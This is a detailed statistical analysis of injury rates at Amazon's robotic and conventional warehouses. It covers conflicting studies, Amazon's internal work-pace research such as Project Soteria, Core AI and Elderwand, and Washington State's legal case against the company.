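Reveal found serious injury rates more than 50% higher at robotic sites, while this study found 40% fewer severe injuries. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because Reveal counts light-duty cases as serious injuries and this study does not count them as severe.

| What happened to the worker | Reveal and the union coalition | Burtch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
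| Missed at least one day | Serious | Severe |
| Came to work on light duty or in another job | Serious | Non-severe |
| Needed more than first aid but kept the usual job | Not serious | Non-severe |

Both findings can be correct for the same set of logs. For example, a group of conventional sites might have 100 serious injuries by Reveal's definition, of which 20 are lost-time and 80 are light-duty. Based on the percentages from Burtch and colleagues, equivalent robotic sites would have 12 lost-time and about 142 light-duty injuries, for a total of 154. Reveal would report 54% more serious injuries, while Burtch and colleagues would report 40% fewer severe ones.

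That example assumes a mix of injuries that Amazon didn't have. Lost-time cases were 78% of its serious injuries in 2017 and 65% in 2019. If we start with 65 lost-time and 35 light-duty cases, the same percentages give 39 and 62, or 101 in total. The academic study therefore implies that robotic and conventional sites had about the same number of serious injuries, while Reveal found a gap of more than 50%. Definitions explain why one result can be positive and the other negative, but not most of the difference between them, which probably comes from which sites each group included and what the researchers adjusted for.

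The coalition's data for 2021 allow another check, though they cover only sites that ship small and medium-sized items and fall just after the study period. Its chart breaks the injury rates down by type:

| Injuries per 100 workers, 2021 | Conventional | Robotic |
|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Light-duty | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Other recordable | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Robotic sites had 38% more non-severe injuries than conventional ones (5.8 against 4.2), which supports the study's finding of an increase, though this one is about half as large. The study's 40% fall in severe injuries does not appear in these figures. A fall of that size would have put lost-time injuries at 0.9 per 100 workers in the robotic buildings, but the actual rate was slightly higher than in conventional ones.

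The chart also shows that the coalition mislabelled its headline figures for 2021. The 7.3 and 5.7 it gives as serious injury rates are the rates for all recordable injuries. The serious injury rates were about 6.5 and 5.0, so the rate at robotic sites was 30% higher, not 28%. The coalition's 14% gap for 2020 also seems to cover all recordable injuries, whereas its 54% gap for 2019 covers only serious ones. The coalition credits the narrower gap in 2020 to the pause in discipline for slow work, but some of the narrowing may come from the change in measure.

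### Whether total injuries went up

With 100 severe and 100 minor injuries at conventional sites, the study's percentages give 60 and 177 at robotic ones. The total rises from 200 to 237, or by about 19%. With 200 severe and 100 minor, the result is 120 and 177, and the total barely falls, from 300 to 297. The general rule is

change in total = 0.77 × (minor injuries) − 0.40 × (severe injuries)

which is zero when there are 0.77 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 1.9 severe injuries for each minor one. Above that ratio robots go with fewer injuries overall, and below it with more.

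Amazon's actual mix of cases crossed that threshold during the study period. The Strategic Organizing Center published case counts for all of the company's US facilities, and the last column applies the study's percentages to those counts.

| Year | Lost-time cases | All other recordable cases | Lost-time cases per other case | Implied change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,037 | 3,846 | 2.1 | −2% |
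| 2018 | 9,526 | 4,196 | 2.3 | −4% |
| 2019 | 12,053 | 9,325 | 1.3 | +11% |
| 2020 | 10,829 | 16,349 | 0.7 | +30% |

These figures are rough and probably too high, because they use the company-wide mix of injuries, which includes the robotic sites. If Burtch and colleagues are right, conventional sites had a larger share of lost-time injuries than the company as a whole, which would make each implied change smaller or more negative. For 2017 to 2019, there seems to have been no large change in the total.

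These percentages can't be fixed properties of the robots, however. By 2022 Amazon's facilities had 1.7 lost-time injuries and 5.3 other recordable injuries per 100 workers. If robots cut lost-time injuries by 40% and raised the others by 77%, robotic sites would have about 50% more recordable injuries in total, but Amazon reported 15% fewer. Amazon's comparison has its own problems, but they would have to be enormous to explain that gap. More likely, the relationship between robots and injuries changed, because the stations changed or because Amazon changed how it handled injured workers.

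### The light-duty problem

Two identical warehouses without robots could each have 100 severe injuries, meaning ones that cause lost time, and 52 non-severe ones. If one warehouse created enough light-duty posts for 40 of the 100 severely injured workers to return without missing a day, it would record 60 severe injuries and 92 non-severe ones. Its severe injuries would be 40% lower and its non-severe injuries 77% higher than the other warehouse's, even though its workers were no safer.

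Those starting numbers have 1.9 severe injuries for each minor one, which is close to Amazon's actual ratio in 2017 and 2018. A policy of using light duty more often at robotic sites could by itself have produced a result much like the study's, with fewer severe injuries and more minor ones.

Amazon began its temporary light-duty scheme in 2018, but the safety director's email shows that it still hadn't reached every fulfilment centre by August 2019. If robotic centres tended to get it first, the comparison is biased toward finding fewer severe and more minor injuries. The rollout order is not public. One could check whether the 40% fall in severe injuries already appears in the 2016 and 2017 data, before the scheme existed. Company-wide, the light-duty rate was flat at 1.4 per 100 workers in 2017 and 2018, then nearly doubled in 2019.

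Reveal counts lost-time and light-duty cases together, so moving cases from one category to the other can't explain its result. This also makes its measure better for comparing sites with different light-duty policies, despite Amazon's objection that it includes mild strains.

### Other differences between the buildings

The type of warehouse could also matter. The coalition counted 69 Amazon sites that shipped small and medium-sized items in 2021, so a sample of more than 140 in earlier years must include other kinds. Those presumably include warehouses for furniture and other bulky goods, where lifting is more likely to cause severe injuries. If most of the bulky-goods sites had no robots, some of the 40% fall reflects lighter products. A regression can adjust for building type, and the peak-week comparison removes fixed differences between sites, but the headline percentages depend on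 how well those adjustments work. Reveal avoided the problem by excluding the other types of warehouse.

Robotic sites probably had more inexperienced staff too, since Amazon only began bringing in robots in 2014. TechHQ's *Half of US warehouse injuries in 2021 was at Amazon* reports that Amazon blamed that year's rise in injuries on having "trained so many new people". Inexperience should raise both kinds of injury, so correcting for it would make the fall in severe injuries larger than 40% and the rise in non-severe ones smaller than 77%, which would help Amazon's case.

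If more strains go unrecorded at robotic sites than at conventional ones, however, the true rise in minor injuries is larger than the recorded one.

The fall in severe injuries is less certain than the rise in non-severe ones. The fall depends on the light-duty policy and possibly on the type of goods, and it does not appear in the coalition's 2021 figures. The light-duty policy could also explain part of the rise in non-severe injuries, but that rise appears in the 2021 figures, in peak weeks and in what workers wrote.

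### Why factory robots look better

Research on factories gives a more cheerful picture. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, studied OSHA injury data from 2005 to 2011, with 445,562 yearly records from individual workplaces. The data don't show which workplaces had robots, so the researchers estimated how exposed each local labour market was:

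exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990 × US robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

The exposure score is high in areas with many car plants and low in areas with many hotels. The researchers then asked whether injury rates fell more where exposure rose more.

American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect safety, such as a boom in orders. Gihleb and colleagues therefore predicted each area's exposure to robots from how quickly the same industries in nine European countries had adopted them. A boom in Ohio, for example, shouldn't change how many robots German carmakers buy.

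An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, was associated with 1.17 fewer recordable injuries per 100 workers a year (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8 fewer), compared with an average of 7.1. The reduction was 1.75 in manufacturing alone. The researchers found no such relationship between robots in 2005–2011 and injuries in 1996–2001, before those robots arrived, which makes it less likely that the affected areas were already getting safer.

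The factory study's breakdown by injury type is almost the reverse of the warehouse result. Cases with days away, restricted work or a job transfer fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but cases with days away did not change significantly. The improvement therefore came from restricted-duty and milder injuries, the kinds that rose in Amazon's robotic warehouses. The researchers caution that data on days away may have reporting problems.

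The study provides little direct evidence about warehouses. Its data end in 2011, three years before Amazon started using robots, and its robot counts exclude automated storage systems. For transportation, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.23 injuries per 100 workers, with a standard error of 1.17, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 to a rise of about 2.5.

There are reasons to expect a real difference between factory and warehouse robots, though. A welding robot takes over the whole hazardous task, and the person who used to do it moves to something else. Gihleb and colleagues found that areas with more robots had fewer people in the most physically demanding occupations. A pod-carrying robot takes over only the walking, and a person still does the reaching, more often than before. Production lines also set the pace for many factory workers before robots arrived,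 while pickers who walked the aisles had some control over theirs. Warehouse robots may therefore have introduced a source of strain that factories already had.

Research from China also finds large benefits. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025), written by the researchers, reports 0.254 fewer workplace accidents per 1,000 people for each additional robot per 1,000 workers. They credit robots with 68.5% of the decline in accidents between 2013 and 2019. That is a large share of a drop of about 82% in the annual number of accidents, and it rests on a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The accident data include only events with severe injuries, deaths or losses above a million yuan, so they would not show a rise in minor injuries such as strained shoulders.

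The researchers also used a household survey, which covers injuries more broadly. In that survey, an increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure reduced a worker's chance of injury by 2.25 percentage points. The reduction was largest for older and less educated workers, and most of it came from workers' existing jobs becoming safer. The effect was not statistically significant for service workers.

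To test whether pace explains the difference between factories and warehouses, a researcher would need to know how fast each person worked and who got hurt. The factory datasets don't include work speed, but Amazon tracks its workers' speed by the second.

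## Amazon's internal studies of speed and injury

Between 2020 and 2022, several teams at Amazon used those speed records to study injuries. One team linked injuries to the pressure to work faster and proposed slowing down the robots. Another reanalysed the data, found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and persuaded the company to drop the proposal. Separately, Amazon's ergonomists calculated how many items a person can pick in a shift before the load on the lower back becomes excessive. The average picker at a robotic warehouse picked well over that number.

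Most of what is public about these studies comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which Sanders's majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The staff saw few of the documents. They learned the projects' names from testimony in Amazon's appeal against safety citations in Washington State, and Amazon then gave them only eight internal papers, all of which they had specifically requested. It gave them no emails and nothing that the largest project produced before August 2020. The committee's *Appendix C* reproduces Amazon's papers, some of which support weaker claims than the staff make.

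### Why injuries fell in 2020

Amazon began Project Soteria because injuries dropped when the pandemic arrived. In March 2020, the company paused discipline for slow work, stopped monitoring work rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The total injury rate, which includes cases that need only first aid, fell 40% below its 2019 level. The Soteria team wanted to find out which changes were responsible, so that Amazon could keep injuries low.

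The team collected more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, and examined 42 variables that might have affected injuries. The strongest correlations were with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker actually handled per hour, and the total weight they lifted. But workers handle more items and lift more weight when there are more orders, so a regression has little basis for separating the effects of the three. The team therefore claimed to have measured causal effects only for the policies that Amazon had changed.

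Four of those policies seemed to reduce injuries: unlimited time off, the pause in discipline, social distancing and the closure of the on-site clinics. In April 2020 Amazon began treating people at their workstations instead. The team thought that workers had reported minor injuries partly to get a break from physical discomfort, and stopped once there was no clinic to go to. After the closure, the share of injured workers whom Amazon sent out for care on the first day rose from 7.6% to 9.9%, as we would expect if the mildest cases were no longer reported. Workers aged 18 to 24 also went from 23% to 32% of the workforce, and younger workers report fewer injuries.

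So some of the 40% fall was probably due to less reporting, and some was due to a change in who was working. Less reporting can't explain all of it, because recordable injuries also fell by about a quarter that year.

According to the Senate HELP Committee's documents, the percentage fall was similar at robotic and other sites, and the Soteria team concluded that the root causes were common to all of them. The union coalition argued that pausing discipline had narrowed the gap between robotic and conventional warehouses. If both rates fall by the same percentage, however, the gap stays the same in percentage terms. The two findings cover different periods and types of injury, so they don't strictly conflict, but the Soteria result doesn't support the coalition's explanation.

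### Write-ups and time off

In roles such as picking, Amazon ranked workers by speed and automatically sent a write-up to the slowest 5%. Repeated write-ups could lead to dismissal. The Soteria team found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after the first write-up for speed, and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team attributed this to stress and fear of losing the job.

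That may be right, but write-ups go to slow workers, and some people are slow because they are already in pain. A picker with a sore shoulder might fall behind, get a write-up and report the injury a week later, even though the write-up didn't cause it. The pause in discipline is better evidence because it applied to everyone regardless of speed, though it came within weeks of several other changes.

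The team also found that workers with 15 more hours of flexible time off were 15% less likely to report an injury. When Amazon seemed to be considering a cut in the unpaid allowance from 40 hours to 26, the team predicted 25% more injury reports, though its first estimate implies a rise of only about 16%. Rest probably helps a strained back recover, but a worker who can stay home with a sore back also has less reason to report it, and the data can't separate these effects.

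The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous time off. The leaders refused both and, according to the Senate HELP Committee, asked for "more granular recommendations" that would not hurt productivity or delay deliveries. In August 2020 the team suggested writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon did so when it resumed discipline in October, but has since gone back to 5%. Amazon replied to the report that it never used the Soteria paper, so the change may have had another origin, though it came only two months after the suggestion.

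The team then calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without raising the injury rate if Amazon increased unpaid time off more than sixfold, filled every position and issued many more write-ups. The Senate staff say that the last condition contradicts the team's own finding about write-ups. The two would be consistent if the model used write-ups to make people faster and the extra time off and staff to offset the harm. Still, these conditions were far outside anything Amazon had tried, and the team described its model's coefficients as "volatile".

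### Rotating pickers in Kent

From April to June 2021, Amazon tested job rotation at its warehouse in Kent, Washington. Pickers spent at most three quarters of a shift picking and the rest on other work, such as counting stock. The rate of MSDs, including those that needed only first aid, was 50% lower in the eleven weeks after rotation began than in the thirteen weeks before. The combined rate at the other robotic sites hardly changed.

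Injury rates at individual sites varied widely over the same weeks. At least four other robotic warehouses in Amazon's control group had larger drops than Kent, and at six others the rate more than doubled. Amazon's analysts called the Kent result statistically significant, but with rates this unstable, eleven weeks at one warehouse are only a reason to repeat the test at others. The Soteria team planned to do that at eight sites in 2022, but nothing public shows that it did.

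The effect on speed is also unclear. The average actual rate for picking fell from 300 items an hour in March to 260 in early June. The Senate staff write that it then recovered to more than its starting level, but the weekly figures in the Senate HELP Committee's appendix show 264 in early July. An adjusted rate for the most experienced pickers did rise, from 307 to about 330. The adjustment allowed for how full the storage bins were, since items take longer to find in a crowded bin. But this adjusted rate had been 338 the week before it was 307, and it dropped when Amazon changed the adjustment formula. The unadjusted rate for these pickers was lower in July than in March.

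So pickers in Kent were probably working more slowly as well as for less time. At 260 items an hour, 7.5 hours of picking comes to 1,950 items, close to the limit of 1,900 a shift the project had first considered. The halving of MSDs could have come from the rotation, the slower pace or chance. Amazon's ergonomists later also cautioned that rotation spreads the same movements over more people without removing any strain from the warehouse, and that some of those people may end up worse off.

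### A correlation at robotic sites

In 2022 Amazon's business intelligence team compared monthly injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. It reported correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. At robotic sites that handle small and medium-sized items, the coefficients were between 0.66 and 0.76, so months with higher productivity tended to have more injuries. At three other kinds of site, they were between −0.17 and 0.28.

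This result links injuries to robots more directly than Amazon's other internal results do, because the link between speed and injury appears where machines bring the work to people and hardly at all elsewhere. But the method is crude. At robotic sites, output per hour rose from 72 items in January 2017 to 84 in December 2018, while recordable injuries rose from 7.2 to 11.8 per 100 workers. December is a peak period, when overtime and new staff may also raise injuries. An Amazon witness correctly objected that the analysis ignored time trends and workers' experience. The peak-week comparison by Burtch and colleagues addresses part of this problem.

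The weak correlations elsewhere are also hard to interpret. If productivity at those sites barely changed from month to month, the correlation would be weak even if speed caused injuries. The team suggested looking into why the sites differed, but there is no sign that anyone did.

### Pod gapping and Core AI's rebuttal

In July 2022 the Soteria team proposed a pilot of "pod gapping". The next pod often arrives at a robotic station within a few seconds, and the pilot would have made pickers wait 10 to 15 seconds for it. This would have given them a short rest many times an hour and reduced the number of items they handled in a shift.

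Amazon's safety chief had already asked Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to check the Soteria team's work. Core AI analysed the same data independently, using daily records from 58 warehouses between May 2020 and March 2022 that covered 10.2 million days of picking and 13.9 million days of stowing. It used data on individual workers and counted only recordable injuries, whereas the Soteria team had relied mainly on site averages and all injuries.

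After adjusting for age, experience, sex and site, Core AI found that pickers whose actual rate was 10 items an hour higher had 0.37 fewer recordable injuries per 100 full-time pickers a year. A worker handling 250 items an hour had about half the daily injury rate of one handling 100. Core AI suggested that this reflected differences in individual "frailty", a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury. On this explanation, people who are good at the job are both faster and less prone to injury.

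Amazon relies heavily on this analysis. According to The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024), the company presents Soteria as an example of how it assigns several teams to a safety question, with one exploring a possible link and another checking the method. In its published reply, Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and points out that a Washington judge found no proof that the pace was hazardous.

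The Senate staff object that blaming frailty reverses the basic principle of ergonomics, which Amazon's own handbook defines as "fitting the task to the human". That is a reasonable view of an employer's duties. The frailty explanation is also reasonable as statistics, but it undermines any argument that working fast is safe. If faster workers have fewer injuries because of who they are, the correlation doesn't show what would happen to the same person at a different speed. Core AI warned against reading the result as causal, and answered "No" to the question of whether Amazon could safely raise its rates.

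They also listed the gaps in their data. They knew how fast people worked but not how fast Amazon expected them to work, and they acknowledged that someone facing a high target might rush and get hurt more often per item. For example, if two pickers both handle 200 items an hour but one is expected to handle 180 and the other 300, only the second risks a write-up for being too slow.

They also could not follow an individual from one day to the next because the data had no worker identifiers, so they could compare an injury only with the speed on the day it happened. The analysis could not link a wrist injury in March to fast work in January. The Soteria team, by contrast, had looked at workers' rates over the 45 days before an MSD and described a "wear-out" curve.

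The same gap meant that Core AI couldn't exclude people who were slow because of an earlier injury. One worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour and, months after hurting his shoulder, could manage only 55. If he reported the shoulder again, he would count as a slow worker who got injured.

In the best part of its analysis, Core AI tried to avoid some of these problems by comparing injuries on days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet. Everyone speeds up or slows down on those days, whatever their frailty, so the comparison isolates a change in speed unrelated to who is fast, provided that nothing else about those days affects injuries. With this method, the negative relationship between speed and injury almost vanished. Slowing pickers by 10 items an hour changed the recordable rate by +0.14 per 100 workers (95% confidence interval −0.31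 to +0.58).

That interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion. If Amazon slowed pickers by 50 items an hour and the effect grew in proportion, the interval would run from 1.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 2.9 more. Amazon's recordable rate in US warehouses was 7.9 in 2021, so the data are compatible with a slowdown preventing a fifth of injuries or causing over a third more. The method also measures only same-day effects, so it would miss any damage that accumulates.

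Pickers with longer pod gaps had fewer injuries, about 0.2 to 0.3 fewer per 100 workers for an extra 10 to 15 seconds, but stowers with longer gaps had more. Austin Nichols, one of the main authors, testified that a pilot should perhaps have been limited to picking. He still opposed it because longer gaps also slow the work, and slower work was associated with more injuries. But he had just described that association as probably not causal, so it was a poor reason to expect harm from a pilot.

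Amazon took Core AI's advice and dropped the pilot. Core AI had suggested testing more paid breaks or more flexible time off, which is close to what the Soteria team wanted in 2020. In 2023, Amazon instead approved a test of more frequent "huddles", short sessions with videos on topics such as stretching and healthy snacks, for people in their first six months. Amazon concluded that the huddles reduced recordable MSDs, but the Senate HELP Committee saw no evidence that the change went beyond the test.

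### How faster workers can have fewer injuries

Speed can raise every worker's risk of injury even when the fastest workers have the fewest injuries. In a hypothetical warehouse with 2,000 pickers, half are robust and half are frail, but the records don't show who is which. Working at 300 items an hour instead of 200 raises every picker's yearly risk of injury by a third. Most of the robust pickers work fast, and most of the frail ones work slowly.

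| | Pickers at 200 an hour | Their yearly risk | Pickers at 300 an hour | Their yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 200 | 3% | 800 | 4% |
| Frail | 800 | 9% | 200 | 12% |

The 1,000 slow pickers have 6 + 72 = 78 injuries a year, and the 1,000 fast ones have 32 + 24 = 56. Fast pickers are hurt 28% less often, so an analyst without information on frailty could conclude that working faster prevents injuries. But the warehouse would have 30 + 90 = 120 injuries a year if everyone worked at 200 an hour and 160 if everyone worked at 300, compared with 134 now.

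Fast pickers can have a lower injury rate than slow ones even if people differ less than in the table. With the same split between fast and slow, this happens whenever frail pickers are more than about 1.6 times as likely to get hurt as robust pickers at the same speed. Adjusting for age and experience, as Core AI did, corrects for this only to the extent that they predict frailty.

Earlier injuries can produce the same pattern even if all workers are equally prone to injury. If a picker strains a shoulder while picking 300 items an hour, slows to 200 and reports the strain a week later, the strain appears in the data as an injury on a slow day.

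None of this shows that speed caused Amazon's injuries. The frailty and speed explanations can both be true, and Core AI's correlation would look much the same whether or not speed was a cause.

Amazon makes a similar comparison over time. From 2019 to 2023 its deliveries got faster while its injury rates fell, which it presents as proof that there is no trade-off between speed and safety. But it also says that faster delivery comes from keeping stock closer to customers and cutting steps, not from pushing people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast workers picked items.

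### What an experiment would have to do

To separate the two explanations, Amazon would have to change how fast people work without changing who does the work. It could choose half of a large group of robotic warehouses at random and impose a minimum gap between pods there for several months. Both halves would have about the same mix of robust and frail workers. The injury rate in the slower half should fall if speed causes injuries and stay the same if frailty explains everything.

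Amazon would need to lower the expected rate at the slower sites, or workers would rush between pods to make up the time. It could also pause write-ups for speed at a random half of each group. If injuries fell where write-ups stopped, whether or not the pods had slowed, the main problem would be the pressure to keep up rather than the number of movements. The trial should follow each worker and count first-aid cases too, since an effect on recordable injuries might take longer to appear.

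Amazon's Soteria team proposed a randomised trial in October 2020 to get round the biases in its own data. Core AI's paper states that "only a carefully designed experiment can credibly measure the causal effect". To address the worry that slower work might backfire, Core AI proposed monitoring the results and stopping early if injuries rose.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, a study by Amazon's ergonomists from around 2022, produced a limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift for pickers at robotic sites. The ergonomists used a digital model of the human body to estimate the compression on the lower back in each part of the task, then added it up over the shift. They set a maximum of 22.5 meganewton-seconds (force multiplied by the time it lasts). Depending on posture, pickers reached it after 1,690 to 1,940 items, and the ergonomists chose the higher number. In August 2021 the average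 picker handled 2,398 items per shift, and some handled more than 3,000.

The ergonomists estimated that the limit would cut the risk of MSDs by 19.1%, a figure the Senate staff repeat. But this is simply the cut in picks:

(2,398 − 1,940) ÷ 2,398 = 19.1%

The two would be equal only if risk were proportional to the number of picks, and in the ergonomists' own model it isn't. There, each additional 100 items adds 0.16 to 0.20 meganewton-seconds to the load on the back, which is 0.7% to 0.9% of the maximum. The paper describes this as the rise in injury risk. For 458 fewer items, that gives

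4.58 × 0.7% ≈ 3.2% to 4.58 × 0.9% ≈ 4.1%

so the reduction is 3% to 4%, about a fifth of the advertised figure.

Picking speed has little effect on back load in this model because picking accounts for little of the load. At 0.16 to 0.20 meganewton-seconds per 100 items, 2,398 picks add about 4 or 5 to a total of 23 or 24. The rest presumably comes from standing and holding up one's upper body for ten hours, so a shorter shift would help more than a slower one. For the same reason, pickers exceeded the recommended back load by roughly 3% to 6%, not by up to 41% as the Senate staff claimed. The 41% is about how far pickers exceeded the lowest limit on picks.

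Neither 19% nor 4% is a measured effect on injuries. A small reduction in load may greatly help a body part near its breaking point. The model covers only the lower back. A limit might help a picker's wrists and shoulders more, because they do most of their work during the picks. The 19.1% still shouldn't be presented as a finding about how many injuries Amazon could have prevented.

To enforce the limit, Amazon planned to adapt software that already showed pickers a 30-second stretching or breathing exercise every hour. According to Amazon, the existing version had not reduced recordable MSDs. The new one would compare each picker's rate with 216 items an hour, the shift limit divided by nine working hours. After 30 minutes, anyone above that rate could choose to take a break. Fifteen minutes later, those still above it would get a message suggesting that they slow down. At the end of the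 hour, the screen would stop giving them work until their average fell to about 216.

Someone working at the average speed of 266 items an hour would get about 11 minutes of rest every hour. People on course for more than 3,000 items a shift would get compulsory breaks every 15 minutes, so nobody would have a reason to rush for a longer rest. The design limited the number of movements in a shift but let people choose their pace between breaks, whereas pod gapping would have spread out the rest time.

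Amazon's scientists designed a randomized trial at the 60 US robotic sites with the highest rates of musculoskeletal disorders among pickers. They would impose the limit at 25 of these sites for four months and compare the results with the other 35. Using simulations, they estimated an 80% chance of detecting a large enough effect, and they considered reductions of 20% and 25%. At 20 sites over five months, the chance of detecting a 20% reduction was only 60%.

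The 19.1% matters here because the amount of data needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Detecting an effect of 4% would take about 25 times as much data as detecting one of 20%. If the smaller figure was right, the trial would almost certainly have found no effect, and Amazon could have taken that as evidence that limiting repetition doesn't work.

The trial seems never to have taken place. Amazon first planned a "pre-pilot" at a single warehouse in August 2022 to see how much the breaks would disrupt operations. According to the plan, one site was too small to show any effect on musculoskeletal disorders. ABC News reports that the company later told the Senate committee it had dropped the idea for "technical reasons" related to the software. An Amazon witness explained that the program could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's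 work.

In its public reply, Amazon describes the project as a test of whether forced breaks slowed work and affected MSDs, and says the pilot showed "the intervention was ineffective". That is accurate if "the intervention" means the software. But if the software failed to hold people to 1,940 items, the pilot provided no evidence about the effect of actually enforcing that limit.

Amazon had other ways to enforce the limit, such as longer gaps between pods or lower expected rates. Four pickers at robotic sites told the Senate staff that they were expected to pick between 350 and 450 items an hour. The ergonomists had recommended a limit of 216. Amazon replies that it bases its expectations on what workers at each site achieve, so that the vast majority can meet them. But if most pickers already work faster than the ergonomists' limit, a target set this way will also be above it.

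## The Washington State trial and the law on work pace

Amazon never ran the experiment that could have shown whether slower work prevents injuries. Washington State tried to prove in court that it does, with the evidence available. Its Department of Labor and Industries cited Amazon four times between May 2021 and March 2022 for allegedly having people do strenuous, repetitive work at an unsafe pace, according to *Amazon on Trial*, the Strategic Organizing Center's collection of documents and press reports. Two citations concerned the DuPont warehouse, which had the company's highest serious injury rate in 2019, one a delivery station in Sumner, and one the Kent warehouse, where Amazon had recently tested job rotation. Amazon appealed all four, and a judge dismissed the citations in July 2024.

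### A duty without a number

Washington runs its own workplace safety programme, as the federal government allows. Like OSHA, the state sets no limit on how many items a person may lift or pick in an hour, so the department relied on the state's version of the general duty clause. This clause requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, serious physical harm.

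To enforce a specific rule, such as a minimum height for a guardrail, an inspector needs little more than a tape measure. Under a general duty, the regulator has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- the work was hazardous
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- it was causing serious harm or was likely to
- a feasible change would materially reduce it

Employers don't learn in advance what work pace would be lawful, and the department didn't specify one for Amazon. It ordered the company to work out which changes were feasible and report back, and suggested new equipment and a formal job rotation programme.

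The first three citations carried fines of $7,000 each. The department proposed $60,000 for Kent because it classed the violation as "willful serious". ("Serious" describes the violation, not an injury.) In its view, Amazon already knew about the hazard from the earlier citations and had done nothing.

In Washington an appeal doesn't suspend the employer's duty to fix the problem. Amazon asked for a suspension at DuPont, and the appeals board refused in July 2021. It asked again for Kent, objecting that the department wanted a "fundamental redesign and retrofit" of a 1.1-million-square-foot building before it had proved anything. The Attorney General's lawyers replied in the *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement* that Amazon had offered no expert evidence against the inspectors' data. That was a good argument at this stage, because an employer must justify a request for a suspension.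 At the hearing the department had the burden of proof, so Amazon could win without proving anything about its pace.

### What the inspectors measured at Kent

The department's lawyers described the Kent inspection as the department's most thorough on ergonomics. Inspectors walked through the warehouse in September 2021 and returned in December to take measurements, accompanied by Amazon's lawyers and ergonomists. The department then obtained a court order to stop Amazon from interfering, and its experts finished the work in January 2022. They filmed workers, weighed boxes, and fitted workers with monitors that record how the lower back bends and twists. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) lists 10 of the 12 jobs they assessed as serious hazards.

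Much of the evidence on pace came from a lifting equation developed by NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research:

recommended weight limit = 51 pounds × six multipliers

lifting index = actual weight ÷ recommended weight limit

The multipliers, each between 0 and 1, account for how far the worker reaches, the height of the load, how far it travels, twisting, grip, and how often and for how long the worker lifts. An index above 1 indicates a raised risk of back injury. Faster lifting lowers the recommended weight limit, which is zero above 15 lifts a minute.

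The state's three experts, Harrison, Rempel and Harris Adamson (2022), in *Declaration*, gave these results for four of the jobs:

| Job | What workers did | What the equation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading trailers by hand | 79% of items weighed over 5 pounds | 5 pounds |
| Unloading trailers with a "destuffer" | 15.6 lifts a minute | No lifting at that rate |
| Building pallets | 10.6 lifts a minute | 8 a minute for items up to 2.5 pounds, 3 a minute up to 7.5 pounds |
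| Scanning outgoing packages | 19 lifts a minute | 15 a minute in ideal conditions |

A quarter of the boxes that people unloaded by hand weighed more than 28.9 pounds, which gives a lifting index of nearly 6. Amazon introduced the destuffer, a portable conveyor, to make unloading easier. According to the experts, it removed some awkward postures but added others and greatly increased the pace, so it didn't reduce the risk of injury.

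None of these four jobs involves standing at a pod station. The experts assessed picking and stowing at the robotic racks using two other guidelines, on repetitive hand use and arm fatigue. They found that the average item was "well above" the weight acceptable for a woman at the 25th percentile of strength, a limit that about three quarters of women should be able to meet. They did not give the average weight or the limit. A job can exceed a limit like this and still be manageable for many workers, so the evidence on pace was weaker for the robotic jobs than for the loading dock.

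The experts' broader argument against the pace was that tired muscles need time to recover, and that a worker who can't stop will change posture and shift the load onto muscles less suited to it. They also surveyed 51 workers, of whom 18 reported pain in the previous week. Twelve of the 18 had taken medication for it, and 10 had at least some difficulty keeping up. These answers show that the work hurt people, but the survey can't separate the effect of speed from that of heavy boxes or ten-hour shifts.

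One of the experts' criticisms may rest on a misreading. Amazon had written that it steps in only when performance "falls below 95% of an employees' peers". The experts took this to mean that everyone must reach 95% of the average rate, and called the target far too high. But the Senate investigation later described a system that singled out the slowest 5%. Under the experts' reading, about 37% of workers would fall short if rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15% of the average. Either rule gives workers a reason to hurry, because someone is always slowest, however fast the group works.

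### The injury log

The Kent warehouse had 14.1 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2016, 13.9 in 2019, and 10.5 in both 2020 and 2021, compared with about 4 for the industry. In 2021 it had 119 musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), which led to 4,644 lost workdays. The job rotation test took place that same year, and Amazon reported half as many MSDs afterward. The warehouse's serious injury rate was unchanged from 2020, but the two results are compatible because the test covered only pickers and counted first-aid cases.

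The log also shows the company-wide move towards light duty. Between 2016 and 2021, days away from work fell from 10,689 to 4,421, while days on restricted duty or in another job rose from 7,112 to 16,471. Hours worked rose by more than half, so the combined number of days per hour worked fell by about a quarter.

Harrison and colleagues weakened their comparison with other sites by giving two average rates for Amazon's warehouses in 2020, 6.3 and 9.0, without explaining why they differ. The second covers only warehouses with at least 100 workers, which probably doesn't account for so large a difference. Kent's rate was higher than both averages.

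### The ruling

The hearing opened in late July 2023 before Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, an independent state agency. It was supposed to last six weeks, but The Columbian reported in November that it was still going on. Amazon argued that its employees worked at a comfortable pace, that injury rates were falling, and that the department had measured the risk incorrectly.

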